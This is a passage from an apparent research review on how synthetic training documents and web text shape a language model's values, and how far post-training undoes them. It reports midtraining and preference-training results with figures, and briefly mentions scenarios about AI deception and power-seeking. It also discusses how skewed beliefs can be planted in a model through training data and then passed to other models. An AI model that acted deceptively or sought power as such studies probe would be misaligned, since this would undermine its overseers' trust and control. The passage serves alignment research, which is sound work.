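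A test of farmed text would need a similar design. Removing one kind of ordinary web text changed the pretrained model's choices even without any synthetic documents. But the scenarios concern what an AI system would do, not what people do or approve of, and the team trained only one model per condition. The post-training also contained little about deception or seeking power, so more targeted training might have eliminated the difference.

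Values that a model learns from added training documents don't always last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model graded both models' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

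| Later training on unrelated instructions | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Most of the first model's lead over the second disappeared after 2,500 examples unrelated to animals. The rest disappeared because the second model improved, not because the first declined further. The original comparison was also uneven, since the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

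Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain why their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues. They added documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added them before any post-training. They also used about 5 million tokens, compared with 5.5 billion in the other study. The effect still survived post-training when Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens at the end of pretraining, but that is roughly a hundred times as much as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. Farmed text enters training at the same stage as Tice and colleagues' documents, and potentially in larger amounts, though it seldom states its message so directly.

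### When post-training does change values

Whether post-training corrects a model's values depends partly on whether the training examples address those values. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on worked examples largely sets the values a model expresses, and that later training on common preference datasets barely changes them. The better and worse answers in those datasets usually express similar values, so the model can learn little about values from the difference. Preference training did shift the model's values when it used pairs built to express clearly opposed values.

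Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily a developer can undo a preference from earlier post-training. They trained 11 copies of a Llama model on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, with the Democratic share ranging from 0% to 100% across the copies. A second round of training on example answers, split roughly evenly between the parties, brought every copy back to the middle. When the second round used evenly split preference pairs instead, the copies stayed close to where they were, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to shift.

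Post-training can also push different models in different directions. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama more likely to put a person's preferences ahead of cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the norms. Post-training in general therefore does not reliably correct any particular error about people.

Ordinary post-training on coding, mathematics and polite refusals contains little that would happen to correct a model's overestimate of how common infidelity is. The error could then spread to other models. Liu and colleagues found that smaller models picked up a larger model's preferences when trained on its answers to ordinary tasks, even though none of the tasks involved giving an opinion.
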